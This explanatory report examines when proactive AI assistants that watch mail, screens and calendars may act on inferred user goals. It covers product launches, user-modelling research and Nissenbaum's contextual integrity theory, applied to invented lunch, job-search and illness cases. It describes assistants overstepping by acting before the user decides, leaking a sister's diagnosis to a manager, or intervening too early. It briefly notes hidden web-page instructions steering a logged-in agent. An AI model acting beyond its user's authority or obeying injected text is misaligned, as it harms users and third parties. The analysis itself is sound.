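# When may an AI assistant act on what it learned by watching its user?

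## What do AI assistants now watch, and what can they do with it?

A proactive assistant is an AI system that uses what it observes to start helping before anyone asks. The chatbots of the early 2020s mostly waited for a question and saw little beyond what the user typed. The assistants that large technology companies released in 2026 read mail, calendars, work chats and web pages, and keep working while the user is asleep or in a meeting. To help unprompted, they have to guess what the user wants. Even a correct guess can be a poor reason to send an email in the user's name, so someone has to decide which guesses an assistant may act on and which it should only mention. Lawyers, philosophers and decision theorists have long studied related problems, but there is no accepted rule for this one.

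### What the assistants see

OpenAI launched its "dots" on 29 September 2026. Its announcement, *Introducing dots*, describes them as always-on agents, programs that carry out tasks and keep going between conversations. A dot has its own computer in the cloud, with a browser, and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. Its user can write to it in ChatGPT, Slack or Teams. The Japanese edition of the announcement, *dots のご紹介* (2026), adds that a dot learns more about its user's preferences, way of thinking and standards the longer they work together.

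Between conversations, a dot reviews the connected apps and runs scheduled checks, according to *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* (Southern, 2026). The tools it uses for this background work are read-only, meaning they can fetch information but cannot change it. OpenAI calls this proactive research. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) quotes the company's example from its own offices, in which dots start investigating a software bug as soon as it turns up in Slack.

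What an assistant can read depends on what the user connects, and through the autumn OpenAI kept expanding what ChatGPT as a whole can take in. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) list additions including Apple's iCloud mail and calendar, credit reports with alerts when something changes, and explanations of the user's health records. A Meetings plugin takes notes on what people say in a meeting, writes a summary with action items, and then deletes the audio. In August Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already spoken of a ChatGPT that watches screens and meetings. Watching a screen exposes more than connecting an app does, because it captures whatever the user looks at and not only what that app contains, including an advert she never saved or a message she read and decided not to answer.

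Other companies are building similar assistants, including Meta with Muse, Google with Gemini Spark and Apple with Siri AI. The headline of Keverenge's report, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (2026), presents dots as a response to Muse. Anthropic announced a preview of Claude Duet on 21 October. It works across a subscriber's connected apps even when her devices are off, and it needs her approval before taking certain actions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s Claude Duet Requires Approval for Sensitive Actions* (2026).

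These products are spreading quickly. At launch, OpenAI offered dots only on some of its more expensive plans, and they were off by default in Enterprise workspaces. Altman told Ortiz (*Dots opens up*, 2026) that the feature needs a lot of computing power and that a limited release would help OpenAI learn how people use it. Nine weeks later, on 2 December, the company opened dots to the Plus plan worldwide and turned them on by default for Enterprise customers.

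### A television gets cheaper

OpenAI's December announcement, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, gives the example of a user who bought a television a few weeks ago. Her dot notices that the same set now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and will "start a refund request once you approve".

To get that far, the dot needs to know about the purchase, presumably from a receipt in her mail or an order page, and it needs to see the new price. Neither record shows that she wants money back, so the dot infers it. It then reads the shop's policy, which changes nothing for anyone, before asking for her approval. So OpenAI has put the approval at the point where something would leave the dot's workspace and reach the shop. The dot looks through everything before that, including old receipts, without asking. Her approval covers the claim, but not how the dot learned that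 she could make one.

This guess is about as safe as a guess can be, because nearly everybody wants $300 and a failed claim does little harm. Still, the user may have information that the dot doesn't. She may have sent the set back last week, or bought it as a present for her father and not want to involve him in a refund. Asking her to confirm the claim with one tap on her phone would catch both problems.

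OpenAI gives five everyday examples in that announcement, and only the television one mentions approval. In another, the dot notices a rise in the user's internet bill and looks for a better deal, which sounds like research followed by a message to her. In a third, the user is organising a volunteer event, and the dot spots a scheduling conflict and helps rearrange the shifts. That could mean drafting a new rota for her to review or messaging the volunteers to ask them to swap, and the difference would matter to the volunteers.

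The general arrangement is that the user gives the dot a goal and defines what it may do on its own. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes "Custom Rules", with which she sets her preferences, and a separate check before a dot acts. Keverenge reports that dots ask for approval before sensitive actions. The line between asking and acting is therefore partly the user's work and partly OpenAI's, since a rule about sensitive actions needs somebody to say which ones are sensitive. (Whether a tap on "approve" gives an assistant real standing to act for someone is a moral question, and a product's settings cannot answer it.)

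One approval can also allow more than the user intended. Since 2 December a dot can sign in to websites with the user's saved passwords, and Ortiz reports that Plus subscribers in the United States can now complete purchases through Wallet, again with their approval. According to the security site Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), once the user has approved a login, the dot stays signed in until the session expires or she clears the cookies. Someone who lets her dot into a shop's website to check one order has therefore probably given it access for the next day too. Xcelcor also reports that OpenAI admits its defences against instructions hidden in web pages reduce that risk but don't remove it, so a stranger's text could conceivably steer a dot that is already logged in.

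### Observation, inference, suggestion, action

The television example has four different things in it, and everyday speech tends to run them together.

An observation is a raw record of what the user did or saw, such as a screenshot, a page visit, a message or, in this case, the receipt. An inference is a conclusion, about the user or someone else, that no observation states outright. An inferred goal is an inference about what the user wants to bring about, in this case that she would like her $300. A suggestion is output that only the user sees and that changes nothing else unless she accepts it. An action is anything the assistant does that changes the world outside its own notes and drafts, including sending, booking, buying and deleting.

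Some cases are harder to classify. In October OpenAI began testing a feature that lets a dot text its user unprompted. The dot can text nobody else, so by this definition its texts are suggestions. Adding a provisional entry to the user's own calendar is an action, because colleagues who can see the calendar will plan around it. Reading is not normally an action, but some programs notify the sender when a message is opened, so even a read-only tool might leave a trace there.

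### Three cases

The television is too easy to test a rule on. Three invented cases are more useful, because they go wrong in different ways.

In the lunch case, a friend writes "lunch Thursday at one?" and the user's calendar is empty at that hour. The assistant could hold the time or reply. Current products can do either. OpenAI says that dots can schedule meetings and make travel arrangements, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. The friend has stated the plan in full, so the assistant only has to infer whether the user wants to go. If it gets that wrong, the user has to write an awkward message.

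In the job case, the user spends a week browsing job adverts, and the assistant infers that she wants to leave her employer, although nobody has written that she does. She may well want to leave, but she may instead be checking her salary before a pay review, helping her brother look for work, or working out how to word an advert for her own team. The assistant could keep collecting adverts for her, rewrite her CV, or answer a recruiter. A mistake here is much harder to undo than one about lunch, because if her manager finds out that she was looking, she can't make him or her forget it. If she did some of the browsing through a work account, the assistant may be running in a workspace that her employer manages.

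In the illness case, the user's sister messages her about a diagnosis, and the assistant infers that the user will want to travel and will miss work. It could look up trains or book one, and it could tell the user's manager why she will be away. This inference is probably correct, unlike the guess about the job adverts. The case is awkward because the diagnosis concerns the sister, who wrote only to the user. She is a third party, meaning a person other than the user whose information the assistant sees or whom its action affects, and the assistant still has to consider her even if it is right about what the user wants.

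### A ladder of responses

An assistant has several options between doing nothing and doing everything. This report compares them using the ladder below, which is not an industry standard. It orders responses from least to most by how much they change outside the assistant before the user has had a say.

| Response | Lunch | Job | Illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | Does nothing with the invitation | Does nothing with the browsing | Does nothing with the message |
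| Remember | Notes that the friend proposed lunch | Notes that the user may be looking for work | Notes that the sister is ill |
| Suggest | Points out that Thursday at one is free | Offers to watch for similar adverts | Offers to look up trains |
| Prepare a draft | Writes "Yes, see you then" and leaves it unsent | Rewrites the CV | Writes a request for leave and leaves it unsent |
| Ask and then act | Asks, then replies to the friend | Asks, then applies for a post | Asks, then books the train |
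| Act and report | Replies, then tells the user | Applies, then tells the user | Books the train and writes to the manager, then tells the user |

A response higher on the ladder is not always more harmful. "Remember" is near the bottom because nobody outside sees it. But unlike a suggestion, which the user can dismiss, a note she does not know about will go uncorrected and may affect a later step. The acceptability of a single response also varies across the bottom row. Many people would forgive an assistant that accepted a lunch invitation for them, but hardly anyone would forgive one that applied for a job. A company therefore cannot settle the matter by choosing one response for its assistant to use every time.

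Like a suggestion, a draft does nothing until the user acts on it, but the assistant has to decide much more to write one. For the request for leave, it must choose a recipient, dates and a reason, and in giving the reason it may copy the sister's diagnosis into a letter to a manager. A user who gets a suggestion still has to work out what to do and how, while a user who gets a finished draft mostly decides whether to send it. A draft can also be sent by mistake, or sit in a folder that other people open.

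Designs differ in how many steps separate a draft from an action. In October OpenAI began testing a feature of Codex, its programming assistant, that predicts the user's next message. According to OpenAI, pressing the Tab key puts the prediction in the message box but does not send it, so the user can still edit it first. By contrast, an early tester in OpenAI's launch material, quoted by Reynar, said his dot noticed that he had forgotten to invoice a publication. The dot prepared the invoice and, once he approved it, sent it to the client with no further step.

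Much therefore depends on how carefully people check before they approve, and there is a little evidence on this from programming. *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) reports a week of figures from the command-line version of Kiro, Amazon's coding assistant. Kiro asked for permission before 15.8% of the steps in which it used a tool, and users approved 97.1% of those requests. In 13.4% of sessions, users had turned the requests off from the start. The approval rate alone can't show whether nearly all the requests were fine or people had stopped reading them. These users had also given Kiro the task themselves, so they had less reason to refuse than someone whose assistant offers, unprompted, to write to her manager. But if people watched by a proactive assistant approve at a similar rate, "prepare a draft" and "ask and then act" are closer to "act and report" than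 the table suggests.

Giri and Raina argue that a request for approval is worthwhile only when the user has a real decision to make. Kiro's new setting applies this principle by having a second AI model review any proposed step that the user's own rules don't cover. The model allows routine steps, blocks those it judges unsafe, and requests the user's approval only when it is unsure.

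## How does an assistant infer a goal from behaviour, and how often is it right?

Unlike Kiro, which gets its task from the user, a proactive assistant has to infer what she wants from what she reads, types and clicks. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes step by step how a research system called the General User Model (GUM) does this. The team also built an assistant, Gumbo, on top of GUM.

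### From screenshots to sentences

GUM takes a screenshot when the user types or clicks. A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, describes what is on the screen and what the user is doing. A privacy filter removes anything it classifies as something she would not want recorded. From the rest, a second language model infers short statements about her, called propositions. Some of these are inferred goals.

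The second model writes its reasoning first, then the proposition, then two numbers. One is its confidence that the proposition is true, which GUM rescales to a maximum of 1. The other is a decay rate, because "she is eating ice cream" goes out of date sooner than "she is a doctoral student". The model writes the confidence number because the prompt asks for one, rather than calculating it. The researchers chose this method because the probabilities inside such models tend to be overconfident.

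In the main example for GUM, a friend's wedding invitation appears on the user's screen, so GUM assigns a confidence of 1.0 to "user is invited to friend's wedding". It also infers that the user needs to buy or rent a suit, but assigns this a confidence of 0.4 because nobody has written it anywhere.

Next, GUM looks for older propositions that bear on the new one. It searches by matching words, and then a language model labels each result identical, similar or unrelated. Newer propositions get preference. GUM multiplies each one's relevance by exp(−2αt), where α is the decay rate and t is the age in days, so a proposition with a decay rate of 0.1 keeps 82% of its weight after a day and one with a rate of 0.6 keeps 30%. (One of the paper's own examples runs the scale the other way and gives the lasting fact the higher number.)

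Finally, GUM revises its earlier propositions. In the paper's example, it already holds "user periodically views ice cream recipes while writing", with a confidence of 6 out of 10. It then records, also at 6, that the user sent ice cream recipes to a colleague during a meeting. The revised proposition is "user is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes", at 10 out of 10. More evidence should raise confidence, but the new proposition also makes a bigger claim than either of the old ones. It adds a judgement about what the user ought to have been doing, which a screenshot of someone looking at recipes doesn't show.

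Gumbo uses these propositions to generate suggestions, and offers one when the expected benefit outweighs the disruption of interrupting. For the wedding, it combines a probable trip to Chicago (0.8), a lack of formal clothes (0.6) and a need to save money (0.5) into a suggestion to look for cheap suit rentals there. If the three were independent, the chance that all of them are true would be 24%. That is enough to justify a web search, and Gumbo did find the first author a place to rent a suit, but it would not justify paying a deposit. Gumbo is designed to leave irreversible steps, such as ordering the suit, to the user.

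### Three quarters right

In a test of GUM, 18 people each gave it 200 emails from their own inboxes and then judged a sample of its propositions. They marked 76% as true.

An assistant that acts on inferences also needs to know which ones to doubt. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the statement proves true, and the researchers measured it with the Brier score. This is the average, over all propositions, of the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where true counts as 1 and false as 0. A confidence of 0.4 that the wedding guest needs a suit scores (0.4 − 1)², or 0.36, if he does need one, and 0.16 if he already owns one. Lower is better, and someone who said "50%" every time would get 0.25.

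GUM's Brier score was 0.17, where lower is better. That is only slightly better than the 0.18 it would have scored by giving every proposition a confidence of 76%, the approximate share that were true. Participants also marked every proposition at top confidence as true. This result is more useful than the score, although the top group must have been small, since participants judged only 180 of the full system's propositions across all confidence levels.

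The researchers also tested stripped-down versions of GUM. Without the search for older propositions, accuracy hardly changed, at 73%, but the Brier score worsened to 0.36. The search seems to have made GUM's confidence estimates more reliable without improving its accuracy.

In a second study, five people ran Gumbo on their own computers for five days while GUM learned from their screens. They marked 79% of the sampled propositions as true, but the Brier score was 0.28. The paper describes that as calibrated, although assigning 50% to every proposition would have given a better score of 0.25. Mostly, GUM gave true propositions too little confidence, which is safer than too much if an assistant is going to act on them. But it means that a confidence of 0.4 from GUM can't be read as a 40% chance.

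Both samples were small and friendly. Most of the 18 participants came from an academic institution. The other five knew the researchers directly or through an acquaintance, and one said they would never have installed the program without knowing and trusting its maker. Shaikh and colleagues expect the results to apply best to technical users familiar with AI.

A bigger problem is that some of the propositions participants marked as correct reveal little about their goals. The paper's examples include that a participant values their privacy, which is true of nearly everybody, and that a participant works at a particular company, which is not a goal. People also readily accept flattering or vague descriptions of themselves, and one participant recommended GUM as a replacement for zodiac signs. Gumbo's suggestions are a better test of whether the system knew what people wanted. In the five-person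 study, participants rated 25% of them 6 or 7 out of 7. Some of the rest failed because Gumbo couldn't carry them out, and others offered to do what the user had already finished.

### Wrong facts and wrong goals

An assistant can get a fact about its user wrong. One participant in the email study had received a phishing email, a fraudulent message that poses as a genuine one. GUM inferred that the participant was interested in its contents and recorded this with fairly high confidence. The participant flagged the proposition as a breach of privacy. The researchers had asked people not to mark propositions they flagged, so the mistake probably isn't counted in the 76%. GUM couldn't reliably distinguish what its user cared about from what somebody had merely sent them. A stranger can therefore cause the model to record a false interest by sending an email, and an advertiser might do so unintentionally.

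Wrong facts are easy to correct if the user sees them. GUM links each proposition to the observations behind it and lets the user edit or delete it. A wrong goal is harder to spot because everything in the record may be true. In the job case, the user did spend a week on job adverts, and the assistant is wrong only about why. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two readings. A person juggles a lot of administrative tasks. If she has also been volunteering for extra duties, she probably takes on too much. If she has important work unfinished, she may be using the small tasks to avoid it. An assistant should help her say no in the first case, and should probably leave the small tasks alone in the second.

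*GUIDE* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent measurement of this kind of error. The researchers recorded the screens of 54 novices working in programs such as Photoshop and Excel while the novices said aloud what they were doing. AI models watched the recordings without sound and picked the user's immediate goal from four options. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was right 71% of the time. Its score fell to 65% when it had to choose the right answer over each wrong one in separate comparisons. These conditions were easy, because the correct answer was always on the list and the goals were small, such as making a progress bar. But the models date from 2025, and newer ones would presumably do better.

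The models had particular trouble with people who were stuck, often mistaking frustration for steady work and missing signs like hesitation and repeated clicks. Some of those signs are ambiguous, since a person who keeps pressing "undo" may be lost or may be carefully comparing two versions. When Yang and colleagues told the models the user's state, Claude's accuracy at choosing the right kind of help rose from 55% to 62%. Adding the user's goal raised it to 83%. But the goal made almost no difference to whether Claude could tell that the user needed help, so an assistant can correctly notice that someone is struggling and still offer the wrong help.

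Another approach avoids goals and predicts what the user will do next. *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on a month of phone use by 20 people. It predicted a person's next eight actions from their last 16. Another AI model judged 17% of all its predictions, and 26% of its most confident ones, to be a good match for what the person did. These results are better than they sound, because the model was small and thousands of continuations are possible at any moment, but its predictions are still wrong far too often for an assistant to act on them.

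*Robots That Take Initiative* (2026), a paper on household and other proactive robots, points out that predicting actions discards the intention behind them. An assistant could correctly predict that the user will open her calendar at nine without knowing what she hopes to find there. Most systems that do infer goals are limited in another way, according to the paper, because someone has to give them the full list of possible goals in advance. A language model has no such list, which is why GUM can come up with the suit, and also why its inferences are hard to predict.

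### Goals that the user does not endorse

An assistant may have the facts and the goal right and still be wrong to help. Software designers usually assume that people's choices show what they want, an assumption economists call revealed preference. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) argues against it with the example of a party guest who has eaten nearly all of a bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping that somebody will take it away.

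They model this as a person with two selves. The impulsive self takes the next item whenever it appeals. The planning self decides only when the impulsive one isn't tempted, and it knows when it has had enough. Suppose a user wants ten videos on average, and each video has a nine-in-ten chance of carrying her straight into the next. Under the model's rules she will watch about nineteen, ten that she wanted and nine that she didn't. View counts alone cannot distinguish her from a person who wanted nineteen. If the website changes its selection and the count goes up, she may be happier or she may just be finding it harder to stop. The website in this model has no advertisers and is designed only to benefit her, but it still makes mistakes because it infers what she wants from her behaviour.

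The argument is about media sites, but it applies more strongly to an assistant that can act. Shaikh and colleagues raise it about their own phone model: a habitual procrastinator may not want a model that helps them procrastinate. They have also released a simple assistant that carries out the actions the model predicts, so better predictions would make it more efficient at helping the procrastinator put things off.

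Suppose a user looks at job adverts late at night after every bad meeting. She wants to leave her job at the time, but the next morning she is glad she did nothing. An assistant that infers "she wants to leave" has not misread her. But if it lines up new adverts for the next bad evening, it encourages her to do something she would probably regret by morning.

The table shows how each error might look in the three invented cases.

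| Error | Lunch | Job | Illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong fact | Her calendar is empty because she keeps private plans on paper | Her brother did the browsing on her laptop | The sister was passing on news of a friend's diagnosis |
| Right fact, wrong goal | She is free but would rather not see this friend | She is checking salaries before a pay review | She means to phone, because her sister wants no visitors |
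| Goal she has but does not endorse | She says yes to every invitation and regrets the lost hour | She wants to leave after bad meetings and not otherwise | She would drop everything and go, a habit she has resolved to break |

Asking the user would usually catch a wrong fact or a wrong goal. It is much less reliable for a goal she doesn't endorse, because her answer depends on when the assistant asks, and at midnight after the bad meeting she taps "approve".

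An assistant could instead try to infer what she would endorse, and Zhao and colleagues attempt something like this. One of their examples is a student who has ChatGPT do her homework although she wants to learn the subject. Most assistants would help her finish faster, whereas theirs is meant to notice her other commitments and keep time free for study. In a test, 12 people rated its actions better at meeting their underlying needs and just as useful in the short run. But statements about motives are harder to get right. On a scale from −3 to 3, theirs averaged 1.30 for accuracy, against 1.72 for GUM's plainer statements. The researchers regard this as no real loss, and the gap is modest, though in the expected direction.

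When a user's plans conflict with what she does, an assistant also has to decide which to favour. Kleinberg and colleagues side with the planning self and say openly that this is a choice. The GUM paper raises a concern about a user who cancels meetings with an adviser to make time for ice cream, and the first author jokes in a footnote that their real self would enjoy the procrastination. The joke contains a fair objection. An assistant that withholds help because it has decided what the user "really" wants has made another inference from the same observations and is using it against what she does.

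### Learning from dismissals and from struggle

An assistant might be able to learn all this from how its user reacts. *Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026) describes Coco, a desktop assistant built to try this. Coco uses GUM's method for its long-term memory. A model also looks at the latest screens and writes down what is happening, what the user probably wants, and whether to offer help. Coco counts its decision to offer help as right if the user accepts and wrong if she dismisses the offer, and it uses these results to adjust its own instructions.

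Ten people used Coco for a week, and its macro F1 score rose from 0.199 to 0.515 over that time. F1 combines precision, the share of offers that the user welcomes, with recall, the share of the user's needs that the assistant catches. The formula is 2PR/(P + R), which stays low if either one is low. Suppose that on one day a user welcomes three offers, dismisses two, and has to ask for help four times because Coco hadn't offered it. Precision is 3/5, recall is 3/7, and F1 is 0.5. Macro F1 is the average of the users' separate scores, so a heavy user counts no more than a light one.

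By the end, Coco was doing about as well as it had on that invented day. Part of the rise reflects a slow start. Six of the ten users scored zero on day one because Coco made them no helpful suggestions. All ten used the version that learns, so the study can't show how much of the remaining rise came from learning and how much from people getting used to the program. The study also misses every occasion when someone wanted help and didn't ask, as Shao and colleagues acknowledge. A thumbs-up shows only that the user welcomed an offer when it came.

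One of the researchers used Coco separately for a week. By the second day, Coco had noted that a visible "TODO" often meant a chance to help. By the fifth, it was offering help when the researcher was filling in a "TODO" and keeping quiet when they were scrolling through the document to check it, a distinction that a settings menu would be unlikely to include.

Coco can't learn from a user's reaction when it makes no offer, and an assistant that learns only from dismissals can improve its record by staying silent. So Coco also searches its log for later signs that the user needed help, such as getting stuck, repeating the same operation, or turning to a chatbot. If it finds them, it counts its earlier silence as a mistake. The instructions for this search require at least three separate observations and a need that was visible before the user began to struggle.

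Even so, Coco learns from the search to assume that a user who struggles wanted help. That is often right, but someone who struggles with a formula for an hour and then asks a chatbot may have wanted to spend that hour working on it, because that was how she meant to learn it. Coco has no observation that separates the two cases. It records its verdict on whether she needed help, and the same model that made the original decision also rewrites its note of what she was trying to do to fit that verdict. The new note may go into long-term memory, which would make a guess about whether she needed help part of the record of what she wants.

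The researchers accept that this signal identifies possible chances to help, not confirmed preferences, and they rely on the user's later reactions to correct it. That should work if she dismisses the next offer. But if she is tired, she may well accept it, and Coco will treat her acceptance as confirmation that it was right to step in. If she had meant to do the work herself, her acceptance trains Coco to serve a goal she doesn't endorse.

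How often this happens is unknown because the user study did not measure it. OSWorld-Persona, a test that the same researchers built from recordings of computer tasks, offers a hint. An AI model played four kinds of user and decided, at each moment, whether that user would want help. With the AI model and learning method from the user study, F1 rose from 0.14 to 0.81 for users who like to delegate whole tasks and review the results. It stayed at 0.39 for users who prefer guidance and want to learn, but they wanted help at only 10 of their 285 test moments, so that score rests on very few cases. False alarms, averaged over all four kinds of user, rose from about 5% to 25%. The training verdicts also came from the simulated users rather than from signs of struggle, so the results are not direct evidence about that signal.

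However, some evidence suggests that an assistant can learn to support a user's learning, at least once the user has shown it that they want this. One woman in the user study was learning new material when Coco offered to write her some quiz questions. She liked them and kept using them, and over the following days Coco got better at judging when to offer.

Whether assistants need a push towards helping more depends on the model. The small models that run on a user's own machine were very passive before Coco's training, catching at most 19% of the chances to help in OSWorld-Persona. Larger models seem to have the opposite fault. *HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, large and small, on 400 invented situations in which somebody had an unstated need, and 20 annotators judged 8,000 of the responses. The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, responded acceptably 73% of the time.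 Of all the responses the annotators rejected, 61% came too early or went too far. Real users might be more or less forgiving than the annotators. But if the annotators are roughly right, training that treats silence as a mistake would make many of these models step in too early or go too far even more often.

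## What makes a flow of information appropriate?

In the illness case, the assistant is probably right that the user will visit her sister and miss work, but most people would still object if it told her manager about the diagnosis. They would object to where the information went, so a more accurate inference wouldn't help. Contextual integrity, a theory of privacy, explains such objections. It holds that people keep their privacy as long as information about them flows according to the legitimate norms of its social context.

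The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum introduced the theory in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) to deal with surveillance in public. Street cameras and shoppers' loyalty cards record things that bystanders could have seen, so a theory that protects only secrets has trouble explaining why people mind them. She borrowed the political philosopher Michael Walzer's idea that society consists of separate spheres with their own standards, and argued that gathering and sharing information must follow the norms of the sphere in which it happens.

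The 2004 article had two kinds of norm. Norms of appropriateness covered what people may reveal in a setting, and norms of distribution covered where the information may go from there. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* (Zimmer, 2005) illustrates appropriateness with medical settings, where people share details of their physical condition but not their salary. Nissenbaum later merged the two kinds. Nissenbaum's short essay *Privacy in Context* explains that attempts to formalise the theory had shown that the type of information was just one more variable in a single norm.

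### Privacy without secrecy

Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, divides the theory into four claims, and a reader can accept the early ones without the later ones. The first is that privacy is the appropriate flow of personal information. The second is that a flow is appropriate if it conforms to the informational norms of its context, or at least doesn't contravene them. The third is that a complete norm specifies five parameters. The fourth is that norms are themselves open to moral criticism, so people may follow a norm that they shouldn't.

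If privacy meant secrecy, a tenant who shows a landlord her bank statements would give some of it up. On Nissenbaum's account she gives up none, because landlords normally see such things. But a friend who tells one other person about troubles in the tenant's marriage does violate her privacy, even though the friend reveals far fewer facts. Nissenbaum chose the word "flow" because it is neutral, whereas "share" and "disclose" already suggest a judgement. She also rejects the common phrase about trading privacy for convenience, because it implies that privacy means stopping the flow of information.

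An assistant therefore doesn't violate anyone's privacy just by reading a lot, such as ten thousand of the user's receipts. It can still do something wrong with a single message from the user's sister.

The theory also departs from the idea that privacy is control over information about oneself. The consent screen a user sees when she connects her mail to an assistant is based on that idea. Nissenbaum (2011), in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, argues that clearer wording can't fix such screens, because they assume that a person can understand everything relevant at the moment she agrees. Nissenbaum wants norms that limit what a website may collect and pass on. The screen has a further problem in the illness case, because the sister never sees it.

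### Contexts and their purposes

In this theory, a context is a part of social life, such as health care, education, family or employment. People in it have roles, such as patient or teacher, and those roles come with activities, norms and purposes. A context is not a place, so two nurses discussing a colleague's wedding in a hospital corridor are outside the health care context during that conversation.

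In the 2019 article, Nissenbaum says that purposes define a context, and that she had earlier paid them too little attention. In her short essay, she imagines a visitor from outer space describing everyone's role and typical behaviour in a hospital. The visitor's audience would not understand the description without knowing that a hospital exists to relieve illness and promote health.

Purposes also explain the norms. Doctors keep patients' secrets partly because patients who fear exposure may lie to them or stay away, which harms the patients and, if the disease is infectious, other people. The same purpose can justify disclosure against a patient's wishes. Doctors have to report certain diseases to public health officials, and Nissenbaum accepts this because it serves health care, rather than because other people's interests outweigh the patient's. Similarly, citizens vote in secret so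 that nobody can bully or bribe them, while their representatives vote openly so that citizens can hold them to account.

Most informational norms are unwritten. They differ between cultures and change over time, and some contexts have far more of them than others. A court has detailed rules about who may say what, while a social gathering has only a few loose ones.

### The five parameters

An informational norm sets out when information may be passed on, based on five parameters: the subject (whom the information is about), the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the transmission principle (the terms on which it passes). People often overlook the transmission principle, although they use it constantly. Information can pass in confidence, with the subject's consent, with notice to the subject, for money, under a court's warrant, or on the understanding that the other person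 will be equally open. Consent is only one possible transmission principle, and the other four parameters also matter, although many privacy policies treat consent as sufficient.

Nissenbaum insists on specifying all five parameters, because the one people leave out is often the one that has changed. A street camera changes the transmission principle, even if it captures the same information about the same person as a passer-by would see. You can usually see a passer-by who sees you, but you can't see the person behind the camera. Defenders of the camera leave this out when they say that anyone walking past could have seen the same thing.

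The table fills in the parameters for the invented illness case. The entries are interpretations, and some are open to dispute.

| Parameter | The sister writes | The assistant reads | The assistant tells the manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | The sister | The sister | The sister, and the user who will be away |
| Sender | The sister | The user, who connected her messages | The assistant, in the user's name |
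| Recipient | The user, as a sibling | The assistant, the company that runs it, or nobody new | The manager |
| Information type | A diagnosis, as family news | The same | A diagnosis, as a reason for absence, plus a prediction that the user will miss work |
| Transmission principle | In confidence, probably without saying so | The terms the user accepted when she connected the app | Nothing that either sister agreed to |

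When the assistant reads the message, the sender and the transmission principle change, and so does the recipient unless the assistant is only a tool. The subject and the information stay the same. By the time the manager knows, all five parameters differ from those of the original message. The subject and the information have changed too, because the letter is now partly about the user and includes something that neither sister wrote.

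Much less would change if the assistant wrote only that the user would be away on Thursday and Friday for family reasons. Employees send managers such notes all the time. The note leaves out the diagnosis, only hints at the sister, and tells the manager what he or she needs to know to plan the week. It is still unusual in that the user hasn't decided to send it. Whether the assistant may send it anyway is a question about the assistant's authority, which the five parameters alone can't answer.

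### Testing a new practice

Almost everything a proactive assistant does is new, so a theory for judging it must allow some departures from custom. Nissenbaum's *Privacy in Context* (2010; extracts published by Internet2, an American university technology consortium) gives a procedure for this. An evaluator describes the new practice as a set of flows, identifies the context, fills in the parameters, and compares the result with the norms people already follow. A practice that departs from those norms is a prima facie violation, meaning that it counts as wrong unless somebody can show that it is better than what it replaces.

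The evaluator then considers the interests of everyone affected, as well as moral and political values such as freedom, fairness and the distribution of power. The evaluator also considers whether the practice helps or hinders the purposes of the context, which is the distinctive part of the theory.

Telling the manager about the diagnosis does badly on all three. The manager gets a little more notice and the user is spared a chore, but the sister loses her say over who knows, and the user may lose her sister's trust. The manager also has power over the user's career, and might think differently about promoting someone with a seriously ill relative. The lecture *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2025) lists trust, autonomy and stability as the purposes of home and social life. People would write to their siblings less if they thought the messages might reach their siblings' employers.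 The disclosure does little for the purposes of employment in return, because managers need to know when someone will be away and can usually plan without a diagnosis.

Booking the train is harder to assess in these terms. The railway company learns the user's name and her travel dates, as it does from every passenger, and hears nothing about the sister. No flow in the booking looks improper, yet the assistant has used a private message to spend the user's money. The computer scientist Anupam Datta has urged Nissenbaum to add a sixth parameter for the use of information, which some American privacy rules already restrict. In 2019 she wrote that she was increasingly persuaded. Without it, the theory can judge what an assistant tells people much better than it can judge what else an assistant does with what it knows. (Whether a norm about a message also covers conclusions drawn from it is a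 further question.)

### Who receives a message that an assistant reads?

The table leaves open who the new recipient is when the assistant reads the sister's message. It might be nobody, the company, or the assistant itself.

Human secretaries are the closest comparison. Someone who writes to a company director at the office knows that a secretary may open the letter. The secretary is also a recipient, and if he gossips about the letter, people will blame him as well as the director. By custom, he reads it for the director's purposes, tells nobody else, and leaves envelopes marked "personal" unopened. These norms work because people who write to directors know about secretaries. The sister, texting the user's own phone, may not know that an assistant is there, and she has no way to mark a text "personal" so that the assistant leaves it unread.

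People who call the assistant a tool can point out that software has read private mail for decades. A spam filter processes every message, and hardly anyone would say that it has learned of the diagnosis. If the assistant is like the filter, the middle column of the table doesn't describe a flow of information. The comparison is most plausible when the model runs on the user's own machine and keeps nothing afterwards. But treating the assistant as only a tool has a strange consequence for the letter to the manager. It means that the user told her manager about her sister, even if the user was asleep when the letter was sent.

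The case for naming the company as a recipient is that the message reaches its systems. OpenAI's dots run on computers in the cloud, which the user doesn't control, so what happens to the text there depends on the company's policies and security. The company might also be sold. In the 2019 article, Nissenbaum worries about firms that obtain data by buying the company that holds it, when they couldn't have obtained it directly. In the 2010 book, she stresses that it is critical to specify potential recipients as well as actual ones. On the other side, a telephone company isn't a party to the private conversations it carries, because law and custom stop it from listening. An AI company could claim the same position only if it can't keep or use what its assistant reads.

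The remaining answer treats the assistant as an agent with its own role. Nissenbaum describes actors by the capacity in which they act, and an assistant that reads, remembers and replies acts much like a secretary. This answer explains the letter to the manager better than the others, since the assistant can pass the diagnosis from one sister to the other's employer without anyone at the company seeing it. However, a secretary who breaks a confidence can lose his job and reputation, while an assistant has neither, so treating it as the only recipient could leave nobody to blame.

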